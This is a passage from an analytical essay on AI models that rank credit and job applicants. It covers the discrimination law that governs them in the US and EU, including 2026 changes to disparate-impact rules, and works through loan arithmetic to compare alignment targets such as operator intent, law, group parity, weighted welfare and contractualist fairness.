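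Adding variety by using weaker models makes selection less accurate. In Kim and colleagues' simulated market, firms hired the best people when they used the newest model from each company, even though those models agreed more than a random mix did. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and found that averaging all the firms' estimates into one shared ranking worked best. Separate estimates did almost as well, and an ordinary shared estimate did worst. Pooling is therefore more accurate than variety if firms are willing to share what they know, but the pooled system would reject the same people everywhere.

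Randomising individual decisions can be expensive. Suppose each of the ten lenders accepts 10% of its high-risk applicants by lottery. An applicant's chance of losing all ten lotteries is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so about 391 of the 600 would get a loan. The lenders would lose about 195,000 dollars on these loans, nearly two thirds of the 300,000 they expect to earn from the low-risk borrowers. The loans wouldn't do the borrowers much good either, because in Liu and colleagues' model a loan at a 40% risk of default lowers the average borrower's score. A lottery among applicants with a 22% risk would cost only about 50 dollars a loan, and loans at that risk raise scores on average. Lotteries therefore make sense for applicants whose risk is close to the cut-off, where models are least able to separate people anyway, but not for those whose risk is far above it.

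A lender may recover the cost of a lottery that favours people it knows little about, because it learns from the results. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a Fortune 500 company's hiring data in which a rule that gave extra points to applicants whose quality was uncertain selected a more diverse group than ranking by estimated quality did. Applicants with thin credit files might benefit in the same way.

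Either approach makes decisions less consistent. Two people with identical files could get different answers, and the lender would have to tell one of them that the reason was chance. Some philosophers think fairness requires a lottery when people have equal claims to something scarce. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this applies to unequal claims, such as those of a stronger and a weaker job candidate. Lotteries at every lender would also favor people who can apply to many lenders, while a household that needs a car by Monday may have time to apply to only two.

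## What the law treats as wrongful sorting

With its two-level score, the lender refuses 100 of the 700 applicants in group A and 500 of the 700 in group B. Whether this is legal depends on what distinguishes the groups, what the loans are for and where the lender does business. An American court would look for disparate treatment or disparate impact. In the European Union, the lender would also have to avoid social scoring and follow rules on fully automated decisions. With an accurate and faithful model, the lender could satisfy all these rules and still refuse the same 600 people.

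### Disparate treatment

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. If B were a racial group, the lender would be doing this if it told the model to mark down B's applications or added addresses to the inputs to keep B out. It did neither; it asked for a ranking by likelihood of repayment and never mentioned the groups.

A model's own biases are harder to classify. The models in Chupilkin's experiment changed their ratings when only an applicant's race or sex changed. That is different treatment in the ordinary sense, but a bank using such a model might not know about it. The bank's legal position would presumably get worse if it found out and kept using the model.

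For most people whom a system ranks low, which traits the law protects matters more than how it defines discrimination. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of certain consumer rights. Of these, income from public assistance is the closest to class. A lender may not refuse a woman because her income comes from disability benefits, but it may refuse a cleaner with the same income for having no savings. People from poor families have much lower credit scores on average, but a lender that acts on that gap is not discriminating on any ground that ECOA covers.

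The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on social origin, property or birth, but it mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The EU directives on discrimination in selling goods and services reach private lenders through national law, but they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin.

### Disparate impact

Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a neutral rule can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The US Supreme Court adopted this doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the company required high school diplomas and test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well.

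Until July 2026, federal credit regulations contained a similar test. A lender's practice could be illegal if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with a less unequal effect.

Suppose again that B is a racial group. The lender accepts 86% of group A and 29% of group B, a ratio of about one third. American employment regulators have long used a ratio below four fifths as a rough warning sign. The lender would reply that its score predicts default and that each loan to a high-risk applicant loses 500 dollars on average. Avoiding those losses is clearly a legitimate business need, so the case would depend on whether the lender had a less unequal way to meet it.

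If fuller files showed that 300 of the 500 people refused in group B were safe, the lender would accept 71% of the group and the ratio would rise to 83%. A lender that chose not to use such files might well lose in court. If no file could show which of the 500 were safe, the lender would probably win. Disparate-impact law could therefore be used against a gap caused by poor information, but it was much weaker against a gap that accurately reflected people's circumstances.

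Poor people could benefit from the doctrine indirectly. If a Black applicant persuaded a court to make the lender use fuller files, the lender would have to use them for everybody, including White applicants who grew up poor. Those applicants could not have sued on the ground that they were poor.

### The 2026 rule on American credit

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, removed the disparate-impact test from the regulation that implements the Act. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims.

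The CFPB's main argument is about wording. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in housing in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), it relied heavily on a phrase in the Fair Housing Act that forbids making a home "otherwise ... unavailable" because of race. The CFPB reads such phrases as referring to the results of an action. ECOA, by contrast, only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a trait. The Federal Reserve wrote the original effects test into the regulation in 1977 because of congressional committee reports, in one of which the committee told courts and agencies that they could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB replies that a committee report cannot supply what the Act leaves out.

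The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear lawsuits will try to even out results by considering race when they design their policies, and that this conflicts with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It adds that disparate-impact liability may burden AI developers and so hold back models that could expand access to credit.

Critics read the same words differently. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, points out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded ECOA. Other opponents told the CFPB that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. They also noted that courts setting punitive damages must consider how far a violation was intentional,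 which suggests that some violations are not. (The CFPB answers that intention comes in degrees.)

*Inclusive Communities* gives the critics some support, because the Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans, which has no wording about effects. The CFPB answers that this section contains an exemption that makes sense only if such claims exist, whereas ECOA has nothing comparable. The Court explained this part of its decision so briefly that it is hard to tell which side it favours.

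The CFPB received about 64,500 comments. Most opposed the change, and much of the opposition was about its consequences. Many commenters warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that "policy cannot override the law" and that lenders remain liable if they use a neutral fact as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group.

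That exception covers a lender that adds addresses to keep group B out, but it does not clearly cover one whose model is trained on data in which certain addresses, names or turns of phrase predict default, and comes to rely on them. Nobody designed that proxy, and the lender may not know it exists. When a lender leaves more of the work to the model, there is less intent for a plaintiff to find.

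### Lending programmes for particular groups

The same rule limits *special purpose credit programmes*, which offer credit to people who would otherwise be refused or get worse terms. Businesses could previously reserve these programmes for people of a particular race or sex, among other traits. According to NCLC, they may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. To use another protected trait, they must have evidence that, without the programme, each participant would not have received credit because of that trait. NCLC expects these conditions to end such programmes in practice. Volkova (2026) reported in August, in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, that seven federal agencies had also withdrawn 2022 guidance encouraging lenders to offer them.

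The limits apply only to businesses. ECOA still exempts programmes that a non-profit runs for an "economically disadvantaged class of persons", as well as those that other laws expressly authorise for such people. The lender would not need an ECOA exemption to set up a programme for households without savings, because having no savings is not a protected trait. The Act lets lenders favour poor people for the same reason it lets them turn poor people away, though lenders have less incentive to favour them.

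A third change narrows the rule against discouraging people from applying because of a protected trait. The old regulation covered acts and practices, while the new one covers only statements and images and does not treat encouraging one group as discouraging the others. NCLC fears that lenders will use targeted online advertising to offer good loans to some groups and expensive ones to others.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the lawsuits

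In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact cases, though it will still pursue intentional discrimination. The FTC announced that it had also agreed to change some of the obligations it had imposed in earlier cases involving car dealers. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that almost any policy affects some groups more than others, so a business can reliably protect itself from such claims only by balancing its results by race.

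This overstates the danger to a lender with an accurate score, which had a good defence under the old test. But the FTC contends that such defences often gave little protection in practice, and a business may change its policies just to avoid a lawsuit. The FTC also criticises the common practice of guessing people's race from their surnames and addresses. Bakker and colleagues give some support to that criticism, although in their case a crude guess based on ZIP codes had hidden a difference between racial groups rather than creating a false one.

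Lenders that try to correct a model's bias may instead risk being accused of deception. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, an article by the advocacy group Free Press, describes an AI policy the FTC proposed in July that would treat "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI outputs as deceptive. Free Press believes the policy could extend to models that correct for bias.

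Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it took effect on schedule. The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

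The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). They challenge all three changes: the end of disparate impact, the limits on special programmes and the narrower rule on discouragement.

### What survives in housing and state law

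If the lender's loans were mortgages, applicants could still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but the claims rest on the Act and on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. Applicants for car loans have no such protection under federal law, so if the same model refuses two people for the same reason, their rights may depend on what they wanted to buy.

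State law covers some of the difference. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws against credit discrimination. Mississippi is the only state without one. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

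New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block them in September 2026. *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* (Lee, 2026) quotes the association's lawyers, who called the rules "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation". The association argues that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The invented lender would have another option if fuller files identified the 300 safe applicants, because it could use such files for everyone without considering race. If the files didn't help, the association's argument would be stronger.

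In 2024 Colorado passed a law specifically about AI. As passed, it required developers and users of AI in areas such as lending, insurance, housing and employment to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026 to allow more time for negotiating changes. The original list of protected traits did not include poverty, but it did include limited proficiency in English, which might have helped an applicant like Li Wei, who was denied a loan because of grammar in one experiment.

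### *Mobley v. Workday*

Disparate impact has a firmer legal basis in employment, because the Supreme Court has recognised it there since *Griggs*. But the federal government now opposes it there too. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the government may not constitutionally coerce employers into making decisions motivated by race. Job applicants can still sue on their own, and the best-known such case about AI does not depend on a federal agency.

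Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, in 2023. The plaintiffs allege that its screening tools disadvantage applicants because of race, age and disability, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she considered the main issue to be whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on these applicants. She thought evidence common to the whole group could answer that question, even if employers used the system's recommendations differently.

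Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. The trade publication HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Miller (2026) reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* that in June she had also allowed claims under California law from applicants across the country, because the alleged misconduct took place at Workday's California headquarters.

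The parties are now disputing whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to add nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to reject those classes and break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer chooses which features to use and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age claim.

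Lin has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate. The case is important because more than 11,500 organisations use the vendor's software. If each applicant had to sue each employer separately, nobody might ever examine the software's combined effect across employers. Even if the plaintiffs win, the ruling will concern protected traits. An applicant whom the software ranks low for attending an obscure college would have to show that the ranking also disadvantaged a protected group.

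### Social scoring in the European Union

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned *social scoring*, whether or not protected traits are involved. The ban applies when AI is used to evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and they are then treated badly in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour. It covers businesses as well as governments.

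The lender's ranking is probably legal. It uses financial records to make a financial decision, and a refusal is not obviously out of proportion to a 40% risk of default. A lender that used AI to refuse people for seven years over a two-euro debt would be easier to challenge in law. Kenyan credit bureaus have listed people for debts about that small.

The rule about unrelated settings could matter more for entrenchment, because it limits how far one bad record can spread. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of a life insurer that refuses people or charges them more because of bank spending data that has no bearing on their eligibility for insurance. The rule is harder to apply when the data is arguably related to the decision. A landlord could argue that someone's loan repayments are related to whether they will pay the rent, and if a court agreed, the divorced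 builder could still lose the flat because of the credit score.

The Act's rules on *high-risk* uses are more relevant to most lenders. They cover AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI that assesses risk or sets prices in life and health insurance, but not in car insurance. Companies must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and arrange human oversight. None of these duties requires a lender to accept someone its model has accurately rated as a bad risk. The Act as passed in 2024 applied the duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for credit and insurance.

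### Decisions that software makes alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. A company relying on either exception must still let people ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

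A lender might try to avoid these rules by buying a score and having an employee sign off on the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in December 2023, in a case where a bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit bureau Schufa supplied a poor score. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could deny making a decision, and the bank could not explain how the score was produced.

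In February 2025, the Court ruled on how automated decisions must be explained, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to understand which personal data the assessment had used and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the company claimed the details were trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide what the customer could see.

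These rights help people whom a model has misclassified. An applicant may discover that the file includes someone else's debt, and a person at the bank can correct it. The rights do much less for a household that the model has classified correctly. The bank might explain that it would have approved the loan if the household had 3,000 euros in savings. Even if that explanation is clear and accurate, the household still lacks the savings, and an employee who reviewed the case under the same lending policy would refuse the loan again.

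### How "obey the law" changed in July 2026

Suppose the lender had told its model in June 2026 to rank car loan applicants by likelihood of repayment and to comply with federal credit discrimination law. The regulation then in force gave a careful model reason to warn that more complete applicant files might produce a less unequal ranking. By August the regulation no longer gave that reason, so the same instruction to the same model would have ruled out less.

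Both sides of the lawsuit agree that ECOA has not changed. Announcing the suit, NFHA president Lisa Rice said, "The statute did not change." The CFPB believes the Act has had one correct meaning since Congress passed it, so in its view the old regulation was mistaken for almost fifty years. If the courts side with NFHA, the new regulation will be the mistaken one, and some of the rankings that lenders produced under it may have been illegal from the start.

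An AI company that wanted its models to follow the law as well as the operator's instructions would therefore have to decide whether "the law" meant the current regulation or the model's prediction of how courts will rule. It would also have to account for differences between states, since a car loan applicant in New Jersey may have a disparate-impact claim under state law that one in Mississippi lacks. A model that isn't given the new rule might keep applying the old one because of its training data. Most of what American lawyers and regulators have written about ECOA dates from before 2026 and describes the disparate-impact test as part of the law.

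## Whose interests a sorting model should serve

A model that follows the lender's instructions and one that complies with the law would rank applicants in much the same way, and neither ranking would depend much on what the applicants need. Developers could train a model to meet other standards. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that a model aligned with someone's instructions may differ from one aligned with their intentions, preferences, interests or values. In lending, developers would also have to decide whose interests or values the model should serve, because the lender gives the instructions and the applicants live with the result.

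To see where their interests conflict, suppose the loans are smaller than before. The lender gains 200 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 1,000 dollars on a default. A borrower gains 600 dollars by repaying, perhaps because the loan buys a car that gets them to work, and loses 300 dollars by defaulting. The lender's two-level score still puts 800 applicants at a default risk of 5% and 600 at 40%. A low-risk loan benefits both sides, earning the lender 140 dollars on average and the borrower 555. For a high-risk loan, the averages are

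$$\text{lender: } 0.6 \times 200 - 0.4 \times 1000 = -280, \qquad \text{borrower: } 0.6 \times 600 - 0.4 \times 300 = 240.$$

What happens to the 600 high-risk applicants depends on the model's *alignment target*, the standard that its developers train it to meet.

| Alignment target | What happens to the high-risk applicants | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's intent | The lender refuses them | The lender, within the AI company's rules |
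| The law | The lender refuses them, except where the law demands a less unequal method | Legislatures, regulators and courts |
| Equal results for groups | The lender accepts some of group B or refuses more of group A | Whoever picks the measure |
| Everyone's weighted welfare | The lender accepts them if their gains count for enough | Whoever sets the weights |
| Principles that applicants could accept as fair | The lender probably accepts more of them, if others share the cost | A fair process, if someone can arrange one |

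### Serving the operator

Under OpenAI's chain of command, the model gives the lender its ranking. OpenAI defended this kind of deference in March 2026, arguing that if it trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It doubts that more intelligent models would solve the problem, because people disagree about values and intelligence alone is not enough to decide which trade-offs to make. It also argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no written boundaries to debate. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who asks for help planning a tobacco company should get a business plan without having to justify the idea.

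The argument is stronger for lending than for tobacco in one respect. Suppose an AI company decided that people without savings deserved a better chance and trained its model to move them up every list. Every lender using the model would make the same adjustment, perhaps unknowingly, and no legislature would have approved it. An applicant who lost a loan as a result would not know whom to complain to.

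However, deferring to the lender also determines whose interests count. Let $w$ be the weight a model gives to a dollar for the borrower, relative to a dollar for the lender. A model that serves only the lender has $w=0$, except where a borrower's gain brings the lender more business. LaCroix expects misalignment to be most serious where the people a system affects are not the ones who create it, deploy it or profit from it. Loan applicants are clearly in this position.

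OpenAI already makes some moral choices for its customers, since no lender can override its hard rules. It says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary. But a rule about loan rankings would mainly limit what a lender does to other people and hardly affect what anyone can read or discuss.

OpenAI's argument is therefore a good reason not to let a model or its maker choose $w$, but it does not show that $w$ should be zero. A public body could choose $w$ instead, and the model would still be following instructions. OpenAI says people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can raise concerns about fairness. An applicant can read in OpenAI's published rules that the model will follow the lender's instructions, but those instructions are usually private.

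### Following the law

If a public body should choose, the law is an obvious place to look. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that the main advantage of using law is its legitimacy. Ideally, democracies make laws through open procedures and hold lawmakers to account, whereas AI companies write their own policies with little public input. In one version of the proposal, a model would follow the rules that would bind a person doing the same job, whether or not those rules apply to AI. The lender's model would then act like a conscientious loan officer, who won't mark down applicants because of their race even if a manager says to.

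That loan officer would still refuse most of the 600, because credit discrimination law mostly does not protect people from discrimination for being poor. Kolt and colleagues accept that the law is only a "lower bound" and expect developers to combine it with other standards. Developers would also have to choose which law to follow, such as the law of the place where the system operates, where its developer or deployer is based, or where the affected people live. They would then need a method for interpreting that law, because reading it for its wording and reading it for its purpose can produce opposite rules, as the dispute over American credit law shows.

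Defenders of the legal target can reply that courts exist to settle such disagreements, while no comparable institution settles what $w$ should be. If voters want lenders to take poverty into account, they can elect people who will change the law, and a law-abiding model would then change its behaviour. Changing the law could take decades, though, and the people lenders refuse may have little influence over legislatures.

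### Equalising results between groups

The lender could instead keep its instruction and add a constraint, such as that the share of good payers it wrongly refuses must be the same in group A and group B. This doesn't require anyone to estimate what a loan is worth to anyone, and it makes the lender consider a group that its instruction left out.

A lender can, however, make two groups more equal by treating one of them worse. As with the larger loans, the cheapest way to meet this constraint is to turn away 343 of group A's low-risk applicants. The average gain per applicant in group A then falls from 476 dollars to 204, while group B's stays at 159. Those 343 applicants could fairly complain that the lender turned them away to improve a statistic. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) makes the related argument that most work on AI fairness rests on utilitarian ethics, which can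 neglect the intrinsic value of individuals.

A better constraint would set a minimum for what group B gains, since the lender could not meet it by hurting group A. But setting a minimum requires measuring people's gains, which again raises the question of what a loan is worth to a borrower.

### How much a borrower's dollar should count

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes *direct alignment*, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, where it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In the paper's example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network. The model succeeds, political polarisation rises sharply, and Mark leaves it running. The system is directly aligned but not socially aligned, because Mark ignores costs that fall on others.

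For the lender, taking everyone's welfare into account means adding the borrower's gains to the lender's, after multiplying them by $w$. A high-risk loan is worth making if

$$-280 + 240w > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad w > \frac{280}{240} \approx 1.17.$$

If a dollar counts equally whoever gets it, the loan does slightly more harm than good, with a combined loss of 40 dollars. For an applicant with any default risk $p$, the condition is

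$$(200 - 1200p) + w(600 - 900p) > 0.$$

The cut-off is a risk of 16.7% with $w=0$ and 38.1% with $w=1$. So a model that gave borrowers no special priority would still approve many people whom the lender refuses.

| Default risk | Lender's average result (dollars) | Borrower's average result (dollars) | Lender's cost for each dollar the borrower gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +140 | +555 | None |
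| 25% | −100 | +375 | 0.27 |
| 40% | −280 | +240 | 1.17 |
| 50% | −400 | +150 | 2.67 |

Above a risk of two thirds, the average borrower loses too, and no weight would justify the loan.

If all applicants have the same amount to gain or lose, changing $w$ moves the cut-off but not their order. The order can change when loans are worth more to some people than to others. Suppose one applicant has a 15% risk of defaulting and would gain 100 dollars by repaying, while another has a 30% risk and would gain 3,000 dollars because the loan would pay for a car they need to keep their job. Both would lose 300 dollars by defaulting. The second applicant ranks higher at any weight above about 0.09. But the model would need information on why each person wants the money, and applicants would soon learn to say that their jobs depended on it.

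The result also depends on how much a default hurts the borrower. If a default cost 900 dollars instead of 300, perhaps because a damaged credit record raised the price of later loans, a high-risk borrower would gain nothing on average. A model meant to help the poor could approve loans that harm them if it underestimated this loss.

Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth less to richer people, and sometimes that its value is inversely proportional to income. On the second assumption, a weight of 1.17 is right if the people who bear the lender's losses have incomes 17% higher than the borrower's. Wealthy shareholders would easily meet that condition, but the other members of a small credit union might not.

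It therefore matters who would pay. Accepting all 600 high-risk applicants would cost the lender 168,000 dollars, more than the 112,000 it earns on low-risk loans. To keep its profit, it could charge each of the 1,120 borrowers who repay another 150 dollars. If the higher price caused no extra defaults, low-risk borrowers would gain 412.50 dollars on average instead of 555, and high-risk borrowers would gain 150. Most of the cost would fall on low-risk borrowers, including 200 from group B. A rival that refused high-risk applicants could also win low-risk borrowers by offering them the old price.

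### Weights, floors and votes

*Social choice theory* studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply it to AI models whose decisions affect more than one person. They describe each possible decision by a list of features and let $\theta_n$ stand for how much person $n$ values each feature. They summarise a model by its *impact*, $\psi$, which measures how far its choices shift each feature on average, compared with choosing at random. Person $n$'s welfare is then $\theta_n \cdot \psi$, and the designer's problem is to

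$$\text{maximise} \;\; \sum_n w_n\,(\theta_n \cdot \psi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_n \cdot \psi \ge b_n \;\text{ for every } n,$$

where $w_n$ is the weight on each person's welfare and $b_n$ is a floor below which it must not fall. Designers can also set floors for groups.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a welfare floor works like extra weight on anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Suppose a regulator counts all dollars equally but requires high-risk applicants to gain an average of at least 120 dollars each. The lender then has to accept half of them, and the floor raises the weight on their welfare from 1 to 1.17, the value at which one more loan to them would leave the weighted total unchanged. A regulator that sets a floor therefore implicitly decides how much a poor person's dollar is worth, even if it would rather not say.

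They also show that a standard way of training language models gives weights to people's interests without anyone choosing those weights. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model on the pooled comparisons. If the training questions resemble those the model will face later, the model affects everyone's welfare, on average, as if it picked a rater at random for each question and copied that rater's choice. The weights therefore depend on whom the developers hire as raters. If one rater in twenty has ever been refused credit, people with that experience get about a twentieth of the influence.

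Picking one person at random to decide gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, but it ignores how much people have at stake. Suppose one of a lender's ten customers would gain 240 dollars from a loan, and the other nine would each save 10 dollars if the lender refused it. Approving the loan does more good, by 240 dollars to 90, but a randomly chosen customer would approve it only one time in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this method loses almost all the welfare that the best choice would achieve.

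The loss was limited on real data, which covered people's choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, rating chatbot answers and resolving trolley problems (dilemmas about whose lives to save). Among the 2,387 people who rated chatbot answers, some did worse than they would have under random choices, whether the method maximised total welfare, copied standard training or picked one person to decide. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

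None of these choices were about credit. Most participants were also judging what should happen to other people, so "welfare" here means getting the decisions one would have made, not getting the kidney. Because the method infers how much people care partly from how consistently they choose, it could give a bystander who chooses consistently more weight than a patient who hesitates.

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and floors "concentrate power in whoever sets them", but leave open who should set them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that either experts or the affected public could supply the principles or ratings used in training, so choosing a training method does not settle who should have that power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that a system can improve outcomes and still be illegitimate if the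 people subject to it do not accept its authority. Even if an economist at the lender set $w$ at exactly the right value, applicants could still question the economist's right to choose it.

### Principles that applicants could accept

*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that the goal of alignment should be AI that can be justified to the people it affects, who may disagree about what is valuable. It criticises the idea that AI should follow human intentions, as well as the popular formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. Both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and neither takes the need for justification seriously. The paper instead proposes aligning AI with principles that result from a fair process. A refused loan applicant has no particular reason to accept "the lender wanted it this way", but could at least consider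 "your loan would probably fail, and other borrowers would have to pay for it".

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, reports that Gabriel and Keeling describe alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. It can fail when the developer benefits at the user's expense. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the same four parties and adds the case where the developer benefits at society's expense. A loan applicant belongs to "society" in this scheme, but so do the careful borrowers who would pay 150 dollars more, so a fair process still has to decide between them. Lange proposes that developers owe users loyalty and care because users come to rely on them. This does not help applicants much, since nobody promised to run the lender's model on their behalf.

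The philosopher John Rawls proposed finding fair principles by asking what rules people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they will have. Suppose you will be one of the 1,400 applicants but do not know which. If the lender refuses high-risk applicants, you have a 57% chance of gaining 555 dollars and a 43% chance of gaining nothing, for an average of 317 dollars. If it accepts everyone and spreads the cost, you gain either 412.50 or 150 dollars, for an average of 300. You would have to give up 17 dollars on average to avoid the chance of gaining nothing.

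In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested how people choose in such situations. Across five studies with 2,508 participants, those who did not know their position were more likely to choose principles for AI that prioritized the worst-off, and to endorse them on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk. This suggests that many people would accept the 17-dollar loss, though the studies did not ask about loans.

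*Contractualists*, who ask which principles people could reasonably accept, often compare individual complaints instead of averages. High-risk applicants lose 150 dollars if the lender refuses them, and low-risk applicants lose 142.50 if it accepts everyone. These complaints are almost equal, so the decision may depend on whether being worse off to begin with makes a complaint stronger. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel argues that fairness requires particular attention to the worst-off when AI operates within a society's basic institutions. The decision may also depend on when the complaints are compared. A high-risk applicant has good reason to want the loan beforehand, but 240 of the 600 will default and end up 300 dollars worse off than if the lender had refused them.

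Nobody has brought 1,400 applicants and a lender together to agree on rules, and doing so for every use of a model would be impractical. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes approximating the agreement that people would reach through fair deliberation, so that no party imposes its view on the rest. One way to do this is to have a model simulate the objections of those affected. But *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports that such simulations still fall short on contested ethical questions, and notes that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted real discussion with the people concerned. If a lender uses its own model to raise and answer the applicants' objections, the applicants have no part in the process.

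*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) suggests a more practical standard. People usually accept controversial decisions by public health officials and car designers, even though they took no part in them. Schuster and Kilov think this is because elected institutions oversee the decision-makers, who can also give reasons that others can challenge. A lender could meet this standard if a regulator approved its cut-off and refused applicants could appeal. But if the regulator approved a cut-off of 16.7%, the 600 would be in the same position as before. A fair process then adds little to following the law unless it gives people with low scores more influence than they have through ordinary politics.

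### What a model cannot pay for

Whatever its target, a model can only help decide who gets the loans that someone is willing to fund. It can still do some good, for example by showing the lender which refused applicants have a risk just above the cut-off. A loan to someone with a 20% risk costs the lender 40 dollars on average and gives the borrower 420. A lender might accept a few dozen such people for its reputation or future business, but it has no such incentive to accept 600 people at a cost of 280 dollars each.

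At a 40% risk, loans are also an expensive way to help. The lender loses 280 dollars to make the borrower 240 dollars better off. A government that could give people 240 dollars in cash, at a total cost below 280, would do the same good for less. At a 25% risk, the loan is the better choice, because the borrower gains 375 dollars while the lender loses 100.

A government could also subsidize the high-risk loans. If it covered 700 dollars of each 1,000-dollar loss, the lender would break even on them. With a slightly larger subsidy, the lender would profit and would accept all 600 without changing the model or its instructions. Covering 700 dollars on each of the 240 defaults would cost taxpayers 168,000 dollars, the same amount the lender would otherwise have lost. But the amount would appear in a public budget, where voters could object to it, and no lender would lose customers to a less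 generous rival.

Korinek and Balwit similarly conclude that social alignment will generally need intervention from outside, through social norms, laws, markets or technical design.

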